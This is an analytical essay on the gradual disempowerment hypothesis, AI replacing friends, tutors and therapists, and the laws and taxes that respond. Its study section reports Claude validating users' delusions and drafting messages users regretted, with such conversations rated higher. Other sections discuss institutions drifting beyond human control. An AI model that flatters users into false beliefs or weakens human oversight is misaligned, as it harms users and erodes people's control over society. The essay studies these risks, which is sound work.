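A woman deciding whether to call a friend tonight or talk to a chatbot doesn't need to settle this debate. Her choice may barely affect society, but it can affect her friend a lot. If he looks forward to the call, he will certainly miss it if she doesn't ring. If it is 2 a.m. and she wouldn't have woken anyone by calling, talking to the chatbot probably takes nothing from anyone.

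Her choice may also matter to a small group. If one of ten friends stops coming to the Friday dinner, another may stay home as a result. If most have already stopped, turning up alone will not bring the dinners back, but she can ask three of them whether they would come if the others did. This is more likely to work if the friends have a coordination problem than if each would rather stay home with a chatbot whatever the others do.

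A parent thinking of canceling the Wednesday tutor can ask her how many pupils she has. If she has a waiting list, another child will get the hour. If she has only a few pupils left and is thinking of quitting, the parent's $40 a week may keep her available to the other families.

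## Whether people who lose roles also lose influence over society

When a tutor loses her last pupil to AI, she loses her income and some company. According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, she and millions of others whose work AI takes over would eventually lose their influence over society too, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" here means slower than a sudden AI takeover, so the process could still be fast by ordinary standards.

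People can hand a task to AI without losing influence. They already leave decisions to surgeons, pilots and fund managers, and they stay in charge because they can change their instructions or go to someone else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and cannot realistically regain it. By this definition, people could be numerous and prosperous and still be disempowered.

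### The six premises

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but they don't do so automatically.
2. People keep these institutions in line partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose some of both kinds of control, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
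4. Where an institution already gains by harming people, AI will help it do so more effectively.
5. The institutions affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they all drift in this way, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

Much of the argument rests on the idea that institutions treat people well because they need them. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages. A general strike would cost it almost $6 billion a month in wage taxes alone, so it has a strong reason to settle. If AI later did most of the work and only $5 billion of the $100 billion came from wages, the same strike would cost about $0.4 billion a month. Governments have also needed soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to act against their neighbors,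 but machines could take over that work too.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, defended this idea in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He said that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three hundred years because those states needed them. He argued that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and economies than their rivals, and that democracy spread as a result.

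Rich democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, which suggests that votes and a sense of obligation give people some protection even when they no longer work. But these countries still depend on the work of the pensioners' children and grandchildren, who would object if the government let their elders starve. Nobody has seen how a democracy treats its citizens when it needs hardly anyone's work, so the history doesn't settle whether people would keep their influence.

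The premise that institutions make one another's failures worse also needs a closer look. At present, voters can rein in a company that mistreats people, and journalists can expose a government that does. If AI makes companies richer while citizens' wages disappear, companies can spend more on lobbying, and the new laws may make them richer still. How far this goes depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence on a 100-point scale, and each loss leads to another half as large. The total loss is

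10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 points,

and people keep the other 80. If each loss leads to another of the same size, the process continues until they have nothing left. Kulveit and colleagues explain why the feedback might be strong, but they don't estimate its strength.

### Oil states

Some governments already depend very little on their citizens' work. In a rentier state, most of the government's income comes from oil or another resource rather than from taxing what people earn. Kulveit and colleagues compare such states to a future in which governments live on the output of AI. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, makes the same comparison. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and asserts that most people in such states live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

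Citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman have little say in government, but most are far from destitute, and many have received subsidies and public jobs. This suggests that a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may keep political power from them while still giving them money. Norway also has a lot of oil, but its citizens have kept both political power and money. It was an established democracy before it found the oil, so institutions that people build before such a change may survive it. *Position* recommends passing a tax on AI early for a similar reason, before governments lose the incentive to do so.

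Oil states are also an imperfect guide because they still need people to run hospitals, fight wars and pump the oil. A state that could do all this with AI would depend on its citizens even less.

### Friends, mentors and therapists

Jobs and taxes are central to the argument, but Kulveit and colleagues also discuss personal roles. They expect AI to make scarce things such as affection, mentoring and therapy plentiful, which they call "not obviously bad in and of itself." They are concerned about what this might do to culture when AI is also replacing people elsewhere.

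Losing a job reduces a person's bargaining power in a way that losing a personal role does not. If programmers strike, their employers lose money. If a woman's friends stop calling her because they confide in chatbots, she has as much power over employers and the government as before, because neither depended on those calls. Therapists and tutors fill personal roles as paid work. They pay taxes and can strike, so replacing 10,000 of them weakens workers about as much as replacing 10,000 accountants with similar salaries. But the comfort a therapist gives her patients never gave her or them any power over the government.

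If the loss of friends and therapists reduces people's influence, it must do so less directly. It could, for example, make it harder to organize. Suppose ten tenants start a campaign against a rent increase. Everyone who joins mentions it to six friends, and one in five joins too. Each member then brings in 1.2 others, and the campaign grows until there are no tenants left to recruit. If members mention it to only four friends, because they now take most of their complaints to a chatbot, each brings in 0.8 others and the campaign stops growing at about 50 people.

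A fall from six friends to four may be unrealistic, since the number of people volunteers saw changed only slightly when they gave up AI for two weeks. A chatbot could also help the tenants by explaining the law, drafting a leaflet or suggesting that they talk to their neighbors. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by asking participants in such experiments whether they went to meetings, joined groups or heard about local disputes.

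People can also lose influence when others trust AI in their place. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a friend about an election. Some friends lean one way and some the other, so their influence mostly cancels out. If all 1,000 ask the same chatbot and it persuades 2 percent of them to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 40 votes, even if nobody meant the chatbot to favor anyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that people's beliefs might come to depend almost entirely on which AI systems they talk to most. This danger is greatest if most people use a few similar systems, because the influence of chatbots with different leanings could mostly cancel out, as it does with friends.

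People in personal roles also pass on culture. Friends and tutors help teach children what to admire and what to be ashamed of. In the past, a culture that left its members unable to work or raise children tended to die out. Once AI does the work, a culture could be bad for people and still flourish. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rejects much of the argument but agrees with this point. He adds that people would still choose which culture to consume, and that they have strong instincts against ideas that would get them killed.

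These links are plausible but much weaker than the link between work and bargaining power. People who confide mainly in chatbots could still control their governments, and having plenty of friends would not guarantee that control.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Researchers have begun to measure a more personal kind of disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

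By one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Suppose a woman asks Claude about a quarrel with her sister. Claude could distort her beliefs by agreeing that her sister is plotting against her. It could distort her value judgments by telling her which of them is the better person, if she accepts the answer without thinking about it. It could distort her actions by writing a message that she sends unchanged, although it says things she would never say.

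Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these distortions. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a more capable one rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table gives the main results.

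| What the model looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. At that rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

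Moderate cases were much more common, especially in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions. The rate was about 5 percent for health and wellness, about the same for society and culture, and less than 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations.

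In the worst cases, Claude told users they were right to believe that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission. It seldom invented such ideas, and more often agreed with what users already believed. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and regretted it at once. The table probably understates how often this happened, because most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot.

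Users who showed strong attachment to Claude most often gave it the role of therapist, followed by romantic partner. Most of those who relied on it heavily had some support from other people but saw gaps in it, and about a quarter had no working support. Similarly, in the surveys of people who use AI for mental health, many had a therapist or someone to confide in.

The rates of severe cases are uncertain because they depend on how well one AI model can grade another's conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the grading model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test because there are only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe." Rare events are also easy to overcount. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone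 would produce a rate of 0.05 percent.

### More common over time, and better liked

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion grew between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. It also grew within the riskiest subjects, so the trend does not come only from people talking about personal matters more often.

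The increase in the share of rated conversations with potential for distortion may come from a change in who leaves ratings. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations have that potential. If a better model prevents 30 complaints about simple mistakes, the same 5 are now among 70, and their share rises from 5 to about 7 percent. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it took several months, so Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to the models alone.

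Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. The exceptions were conversations in which users showed signs, often by expressing regret, that they had acted or judged against their own values. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

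If companies trained AI simply to earn high ratings, it might learn to mislead people more often. Sharma and colleagues tested a program like those that score a model's answers during training, using 360 prompts written to tempt the model into giving distorting answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not make distorting ones much more or less common, so the program neither reproduced the users' preference for them nor corrected for it.

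### From one conversation to a whole society

The study cannot show whether people are losing influence over society. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next, and had no information about their jobs, votes or friends. They also distinguish disempowerment from the loss of roles. In their example, someone who values lasting friendships may understand her situation fully and put effort into her friends, yet find friendship hard to sustain because the people around her have other priorities. She is not disempowered by their definition. A woman whose friends have all turned to chatbots could be in the same position.

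Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen whether or not many conversations with AI are distorted. An economy could stop needing people even if no chatbot had ever misled them. But they propose that the two are connected, because people who work with AI will probably outcompete people who work alone before AI outcompetes everyone. Suppose a newspaper editor who lets AI choose the stories publishes twice as much as an editor who chooses them herself, and wins over the second editor's readers. News would then reflect human judgment less, even though a human editor still had a job. The study contains no evidence on how often this happens.

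### Strikes and backlash

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens the loss of influence. People also notice what is happening to them and resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organize than the machine breakers were.

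He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party could choose to restrict AI. A global and permanent loss of influence would have to happen despite these differences.

Personal roles matter in Jedlička's account because giving them to AI could increase either support for AI or opposition to it. Children who grow up with AI caregivers may become attached to them and later defend AI politically, or they may feel that AI controls them and rebel. Psychologists call the second response reactance, an urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat. If reactance is common, replacing friends and tutors with AI could create the opposition that Kulveit and colleagues leave out.

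Jedlička defines a social singularity as an upheaval, caused by people's expectations about advanced AI, that is large enough to redirect the technology's development. The upheaval could come before advanced AI does, and might even prevent it. He does not predict when this would happen, and he accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

The best reply is that resistance often works only when the people resisting are needed. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because the studios couldn't make new shows without writers. If AI had already been able to write the shows, the strike would have cost the studios much less. The machine breakers were easier to replace, and they had only a brief effect. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on people.

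Unrest could also make things worse. Duvenaud imagines a country where 30 or 40 percent of people have no job and plenty of time to block roads. He thinks its government would restrict their freedom to protest, because it would no longer need them to move about freely and go to work. Jedlička also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power. A government's ability to put down such a revolt would depend partly on whether its police and army were still made up of people.

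### Jobs that do not exist yet

Another objection is that people have always found new work. When tractors replaced farmhands, the farmhands' children went to work in factories and offices and ended up with more political power. Payroll data show no widespread job losses from AI so far.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* replies that AI could differ from earlier technologies because its abilities are so broad. Tractors can't do office work, so people who left farms could take office jobs. If AI can learn new jobs as fast as people can, it may fill those too. This argument applies to AI that can do nearly everything people can at a lower cost. As long as AI needs human help with part of a job, it can make the people who provide that help more valuable.

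Economists would add that people could find work even if AI were better at everything. An AI might be better than any person at both designing medicines and walking dogs, but if computing power is scarce, it makes sense to use it for medicines and leave dog walking to people. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks involving people may cost more than it is worth. If a person's work is worth $8 an hour, but employing them causes delays and extra checking that cost $10 an hour, nobody would employ them even if they worked for free.

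People may also want certain things only from other people. The students who texted a stranger became less lonely, while those who texted a chatbot did not. Human tutors, nurses and musicians might therefore keep their customers for a long time. Such jobs would preserve incomes and friendships, but they would give workers less power than factory jobs once did, because a strike by musicians, for example, does not threaten the government's revenue.

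### Owning the machines

Davidson objects that people don't need wages to have economic power. If AI does all the work and people own the AI, all the income goes to people. He thinks the argument lacks a reason why AI systems would come to own property themselves, since the owner of a company can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it.

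But most people own very little. Suppose ten people live on an island that produces 100 units of income a year. Each earns 6 in wages, and one of them also earns 40 from owning all the machines. AI then replaces all ten at work and raises output to 1,000, all of which goes to the owner. People as a group still receive everything the island produces, but nine of the ten receive nothing. A tax of 10 percent, shared among the nine, would give each of them about 11, almost double their old wage. But they would depend on that tax and could no longer defend it by refusing to work.

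Davidson agrees that this would concentrate power in very few hands. As one remedy, he suggests that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI and require them to invest it and live on the returns. Someone with $500,000 invested at 4 percent would receive $20,000 a year without parliament having to vote on it each year.

Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied to Davidson that property rights also depend on the state. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments has no other income if the state takes them or lets others take them.

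Duvenaud points to the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created. This example is weaker evidence against Davidson's case than it seems, because the aristocrats owned farmland rather than the factories that produced the new wealth, and Davidson imagines people who own the AI companies themselves. Duvenaud says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small share of the income forever. He thinks they would still be very vulnerable, as nominal owners of an economy they neither run nor understand.

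### Votes, and the people in charge

Duvenaud doubts that citizens could keep control by voting, and notes that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. He expects politicians to promise that humans will stay in charge and then find that they can't deliver. A country that insisted on slow human decisions might fall behind its rivals in wealth or military power, so whichever party won would face the same pressure.

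Davidson doubts that this pressure could disempower everyone. A small number of people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies. If AI is aligned, meaning it does what the people in charge of it want, those leaders can ask it whether they are about to lose control and get a truthful answer. They also deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish a rival who breaks an agreement, which makes agreements easier to maintain. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that isn't aligned.

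Kulveit thinks this exaggerates how much leaders control. A chief executive who stops pursuing profit may soon lose the job, so in many ways she serves the company. His other example is Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name, although the king long ago lost his say over how much it collects and how the money is spent. AI working for a government could similarly serve the institution while the government's human leaders approved whatever the AI proposed.

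Another participant replied that English kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. On this reading, British history is a better example of a violent struggle between people than of a gradual loss of power that nobody noticed.

Davidson accepts that governments may stop looking after citizens whose work they don't need, and that a few owners and officials could end up with most of the power. A tutor who has lost her pupils would then lose her influence too, whether it passed to other people or to machines. The dispute over whether leaders would keep their power matters more for choosing a remedy, since limits on what powerful people can do would not help if those people had lost control themselves.

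Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he rejects, in which people prefer AI that flatters them, companies compete to supply it, and hardly anyone hears that humanity is losing control. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. The higher ratings for potentially distorting conversations fit one part of it, as does the experiment in which over half of participants preferred an AI that agreed with them. Neither result shows that people would reject an honest warning about something as serious as losing control of their government.

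Davidson also objects that handing decisions to AI may be good for people. A ten-year-old is better off if adults make the big decisions, and well-aligned AI might likewise serve people's interests better than they could themselves. But children can make their own decisions once they grow up. Adults who hand decisions to AI would need a comparable way to take them back if the AI served them badly.

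### An AI representative for everyone

If companies and governments use AI to get what they want, people could have AI act for them too. A personal AI could read a proposed law, work out how it would affect its owner, and negotiate with other people's AIs. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing these representatives. But Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that they would help only somewhat, because companies and states would have AI as well.

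Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them because they are human. If both sides use AI instead, the company can buy a stronger model and run it for longer. Companies also have more to gain from AI than individuals do, because a person's brain is already good at pursuing that person's goals, while a company has to coordinate many employees who forget things, misunderstand one another and disagree. AI could remove many of these problems, so companies could grow stronger relative to individuals even if everyone had a good representative.

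The company's AIs can also share a single goal, whereas the AIs of a million customers have different goals. One reply to Kulveit is that personal AIs could still coordinate far better than human negotiators do, if their owners have enough in common. For example, tenants in a thousand buildings could discover within minutes that they share a landlord and a complaint. Another suggestion is for the government to give every citizen an equally powerful AI and have these AIs debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. Kulveit thinks that people would need a state committed to preserving their power, and that personal AIs can't replace one.

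Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens have AI strong enough to organize an effective protest, and expects governments to keep the best models for themselves. An AI representative would also stop representing its owner if she let it decide what she should want, as some users in Sharma and colleagues' study appeared to do.

### Waiting to see

Davidson thinks people can wait to tackle gradual disempowerment because it would happen slowly enough for them to understand it and respond, with help from better AI than they have now. Duvenaud is much less hopeful. He puts the chance that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, and compares the danger to a world war, which people may see coming and still fail to prevent. Neither man derives his numbers from data.

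If people's bargaining power shrinks while they wait, as it does in the example of the general strike, they will understand the problem better by the time they act but have less power to do anything about it.

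## How laws, social norms and product design can change the choices

Governments, schools and companies have begun to keep AI out of some roles that people used to fill. They have acted mostly to protect children and people in crisis, and rarely to protect friendships. Their measures affect different steps of the five-step argument. A rule against flattering chatbots affects whether the choice to use AI is good for the user, and a ban on AI therapy affects whether AI takes a person's place. A tax affects the spillovers, and a pledge among parents affects how AI spreads.

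### Rules for companion chatbots

California's first law on companion chatbots took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. Companies must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must refer anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis service. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break at least every three hours. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with laws of this kind by midyear. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors.

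Few users seem to mistake a chatbot for a person, so reminding them that it is software probably does little. Abhigna Yerabati, for example, gave ChatGPT a name but knew it was software. Suggesting a break could do more for someone who has lost track of time, though users can easily dismiss the suggestion. Most of the state laws also exempt products whose main purpose is not companionship, such as virtual assistants, so someone who confides in a general-purpose assistant every night may never see a reminder.

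California went further on September 10, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, which OpenAI supported (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, children's accounts will have time limits, no notifications and a restricted memory of earlier conversations, and only a parent will be able to change these settings.

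*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyzes an earlier version of the bill that set children's limits at one hour per conversation and two hours a day. That version gave companies until July 1, 2027 to comply, so it will be some time before there is evidence on whether the limits help children. Yerabati's 540 hours came to roughly four hours a day, but the limits would not have applied to her because she is an adult.

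The law also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against excessive flattery, or against manipulative answers that foster reliance and isolate children from friends and family. This addresses the loss of human company more directly than a time limit does. A child can spend an hour talking to a chatbot instead of watching television without losing any time with other people, but even ten minutes with a chatbot that keeps agreeing that nobody else understands her may make her withdraw considerably from friends and family.

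Industry groups objected that the bill was burdensome and would cost startups disproportionately. The law requires companies to notify a parent of a credible threat of imminent self-harm, which could bring help in time. But many adults confide in AI to avoid worrying someone, and a teenager with the same motive may say less to the chatbot or move to a service that ignores the law.

CalMatters reports that Newsom also signed a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16. Few children have such toys yet, so the moratorium takes little away. If the models of lock-in are right, keeping a product from becoming common is easier than getting people to give it up afterward.

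After the mother of a 14-year-old who had died sued Character.AI, the company capped use by under-18s at two hours a day, banned open-ended chats for them and began to phase out their access, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). Young users filled forums with posts about their grief, and some wrote that they were losing the only "person" who listened. Teenagers who leave can also switch to other companion apps, several of them run by less scrupulous companies, so a company that acts alone gives up customers and may not reduce the number of teenagers who confide in AI.

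### Ten days' notice in China

China's rules on humanlike AI took effect on July 15, 2026, and apply to adults as well as minors. They cover services that imitate a person's character and conversational style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties. Providers must not design their services to replace real social interaction, or cater to users so much that they become dependent and their relationships suffer. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must remind users how long they have been talking. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companion services.

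China introduced its rules on AI companion bots partly in response to a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors. Over a fifth agreed that they would rather talk only to AI than to people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Xinhua is a state news agency, and children who agree with that statement may still spend a lot of time with friends.

The largest companies went further than China's AI companion rules required. Doubao, an AI app with about 345 million monthly users, and Qwen, with about 166 million, both gave users about ten days' notice before shutting down the feature that let them build their own characters. Some users had modeled characters on dead relatives, and others had talked to the same character every day for two years and thought of it as a lover, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.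 Some parents were relieved. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that Qwen's users would also lose their previous conversations.

The highest fine is about $30,000, which hardly explains the companies' haste. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering a service, and they require a safety assessment before a service launches. Because the meaning of "ongoing emotional interaction" was unclear, it was safer for a large company to remove the feature than to guess what the term covered.

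Smaller apps kept running, and Doubao's owner directed users to its own companion app, Maoxiang. Minors there see only four characters, all teachers or homework helpers, but they can get around this by registering with an adult's identity or phone number. If most users moved to another app, the shutdown took away their old companions without returning them to human company. Researchers could check by measuring how often former users of the feature saw friends before and after July 15, and comparing the change with that among people who had used only the ordinary assistant. Because millions of users lost the feature together, such a study could also examine groups of friends who all had to stop at once, which the two-week experiment with paid volunteers could not do.

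Just Security argues that the United States should also treat emotional dependence as a risk for adults, not only for children or people in crisis. It concedes that the same use can be a harmless comfort for one person and make another dependent, and that people can start to confide in a writing assistant. China's rules exempt work assistants and educational services, which account for most of the practical use that, based on the deactivation experiment, may be displacing human contact.

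### Keeping AI out of therapy and classrooms

A more direct approach is to reserve some roles for people by law. Illinois did this for therapy in August 2025, shortly after Nevada. Its law allows only licensed professionals to offer counseling, and Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists* reports that it also forbids them to use AI to make therapeutic decisions or communicate with patients. Fines go up to $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada.

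Five more states followed in 2026, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) reports:

| State | What the law restricts | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | AI that delivers mental health services independently | June 17, 2026 |
| Tennessee | AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | July 1, 2026 |
| Maine | AI therapy without a licensed professional | July 29, 2026 |
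| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by therapists | August 12, 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Therapy by anyone unlicensed, and AI that makes treatment decisions | January 1, 2027 |

Utah chose a milder rule that lets chatbots talk to users about their mental health if the chatbots identify themselves as software and keep what users tell them private (Quartz, 2026).

These laws restrict what companies and therapists may offer, but not what people may ask ChatGPT. The headline of Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* (2025) makes the same point. Suppose 100 people in Illinois would have used a specialized therapy app, and without it 10 see a therapist, 60 confide in a general-purpose chatbot and 30 go without help. The ban would then have moved more people to a product that wasn't designed for therapy than to human care.

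The actual numbers could be better or worse than these. They matter because the trials of AI therapy were more encouraging for supervised products than for ordinary chatbots. The Illinois law may even rule out the setup used in the social anxiety trial, where a psychologist read every AI message before it went to a patient. A ban also does not shorten a 67-day wait, and Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* notes that many companies are trying to expand access with AI because of the shortage of providers.

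The case for the laws is strongest where a company leads people to believe that they are getting the equivalent of a licensed therapist. A patient who believes this may cancel appointments she would otherwise have kept. Tennessee's law addresses that mistake without restricting other uses, so it probably does the least harm to people without a therapist. Rhode Island's law starts later, so researchers could measure its effects by comparing therapy appointments there with those in a neighboring state before and after January 2027.

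Schools have more control over how people use AI, at least during the school day. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. A ban covers the whole class, so no child falls behind her classmates by obeying it. On the related problem of screen use, California lets individual families opt out of school laptops, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026), but a child whose family opts out may be the only one in the room without a screen.

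The evidence on learning supports banning AI that gives students answers while allowing tools that instructors have designed. A general ban on AI in schools takes away the useful tools too. The loss is greatest for children whose parents can't pay for a tutor or help with schoolwork themselves, since other families can make up for it at home.

### Assistants that send people to other people

An assistant can also be useful without taking a person's place. A woman who complains about her sister could get help planning what to say to her, like the participants who rehearsed difficult conversations. A student could get a hint and a suggestion to compare notes with a classmate.

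AI companies have published principles that address how users come to rely on their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and an October 2025 update added guidance against language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, two of which are human agency and care. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code doesn't have to learn to write it, but Claude should care whether a person who relies on it for emotional support has other people to turn to.

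Respect for users' choices limits how far an assistant can go in steering them toward other people. OpenAI says it wants models to follow instructions within set limits, rather than decide for themselves what would benefit humanity, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom." An assistant that refused to discuss a breakup until the user had called a friend would be overriding his choice, but it could help him and then ask whether anyone else knew about the breakup without doing so.

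*AB 1988*, from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill that proposed a "crisis interruption pause," in which a companion chatbot stops responding to a user who expresses a desire to harm themselves or others, to encourage them to seek human support. The pause might be the push a user needs to talk to a sister in the next room, but a user with nobody to call would lose the only thing responding to them.

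Published principles also don't guarantee how an assistant will behave, as Claude showed when it agreed with users' delusions. A better test would give half of a large group of users an assistant that occasionally suggests contacting someone, then compare how many people each half sees or calls. The man who had 100 midnight conversations with an assistant had 24 fewer conversations with people because of them. If the assistant made one suggestion every night, and one in ten led to a call he would not otherwise have made, he would gain 10 calls and his net loss would fall to 14. If the suggestions annoyed him and he switched to another chatbot, they would achieve nothing.

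That second possibility gives companies a reason not to redesign their assistants to send users to their friends. A company that did so might lose users to a competitor with a more flattering assistant, even if every company would be content to make the change as long as the others did too. California's rule on flattery removes this worry for children's accounts because it binds every company.

### Making AI dearer or people cheaper

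Spillovers are the usual argument for a tax. If a choice costs other people $10, a $10 tax leads the chooser to take that cost into account. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas apply this to the layoff trap, in which each firm ignores most of the spending that its layoffs take from other firms. They propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that falls on others.

In the earlier example with 100 firms, replacing a worker saves a firm 0.7 and reduces all firms' sales by 0.35, of which the firm itself bears 0.0035. The tax is therefore 0.3465 per task. What remains of the firm's saving is

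0.7 − 0.0035 − 0.3465 = 0.35,

so it automates 35 percent of its tasks instead of 70. That is the share the firms would have chosen together.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that other remedies don't do this. A tax on profits fails because it takes the same percentage whatever a firm decides. If automating more earns a firm 6 extra and the government takes a fifth of its profits, the firm still gains almost 5. A universal basic income helps people who lose their jobs but doesn't change the firm's incentive to automate. Retraining reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. However, the government could spend the revenue from an automation tax on retraining, then lower the tax as workers recovered more of their income. If they recovered 60 percent instead of 30, a tax of about 0.2 would be enough.

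A tax on automation would be difficult to put into practice. A tax office can count workers who leave, but it can't easily count tasks that a new company automated from the start. Firms in a country with the tax may lose business to firms elsewhere. The right rate also depends on how much of their lost income displaced workers recover, which nobody knows in advance. If their new jobs paid better than the old ones, the tax would discourage automation that was already too slow.

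The tax is also designed to address lost spending, not lost company or mentoring. A human tutor at $40 a week costs about $173 a month, so making a $20 monthly AI tutor subscription equally expensive would take a tax of roughly $150 a month. Families who could never afford a human tutor would then lose the AI tutor as well.

A subsidy for human help avoids that, but much of it goes to people who would have paid for the help anyway. Suppose five families still employ a tutor and five have switched to AI, and a subsidy of $15 a week per family brings two back. The government then pays $105 a week for seven families. That is $52.50 for each family that returned, which is more than the tutor's whole fee. The five families who had stayed are better off, but the subsidy buys little additional tutoring.

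The Ithaca railway suggests a cheaper approach, which is to pay for keeping a service available instead of paying for every lesson or appointment. Residents valued having a train available when they needed one, but passengers' fares didn't cover that. Similarly, a school could pay a tutor to keep two hours a week open for any child who falls behind, or a town could pay a therapist to hold back a few appointments for emergencies. Friends don't charge a fee that a town could subsidize, but a town can pay for a hall where a club meets.

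### Pledges that start only when enough people sign

Parents have tried to solve a similar problem with smartphones. In the American pledge Wait Until 8th, parents promise not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The promise takes effect only once ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed, so a family that signs does not risk making its child the only one without a phone.

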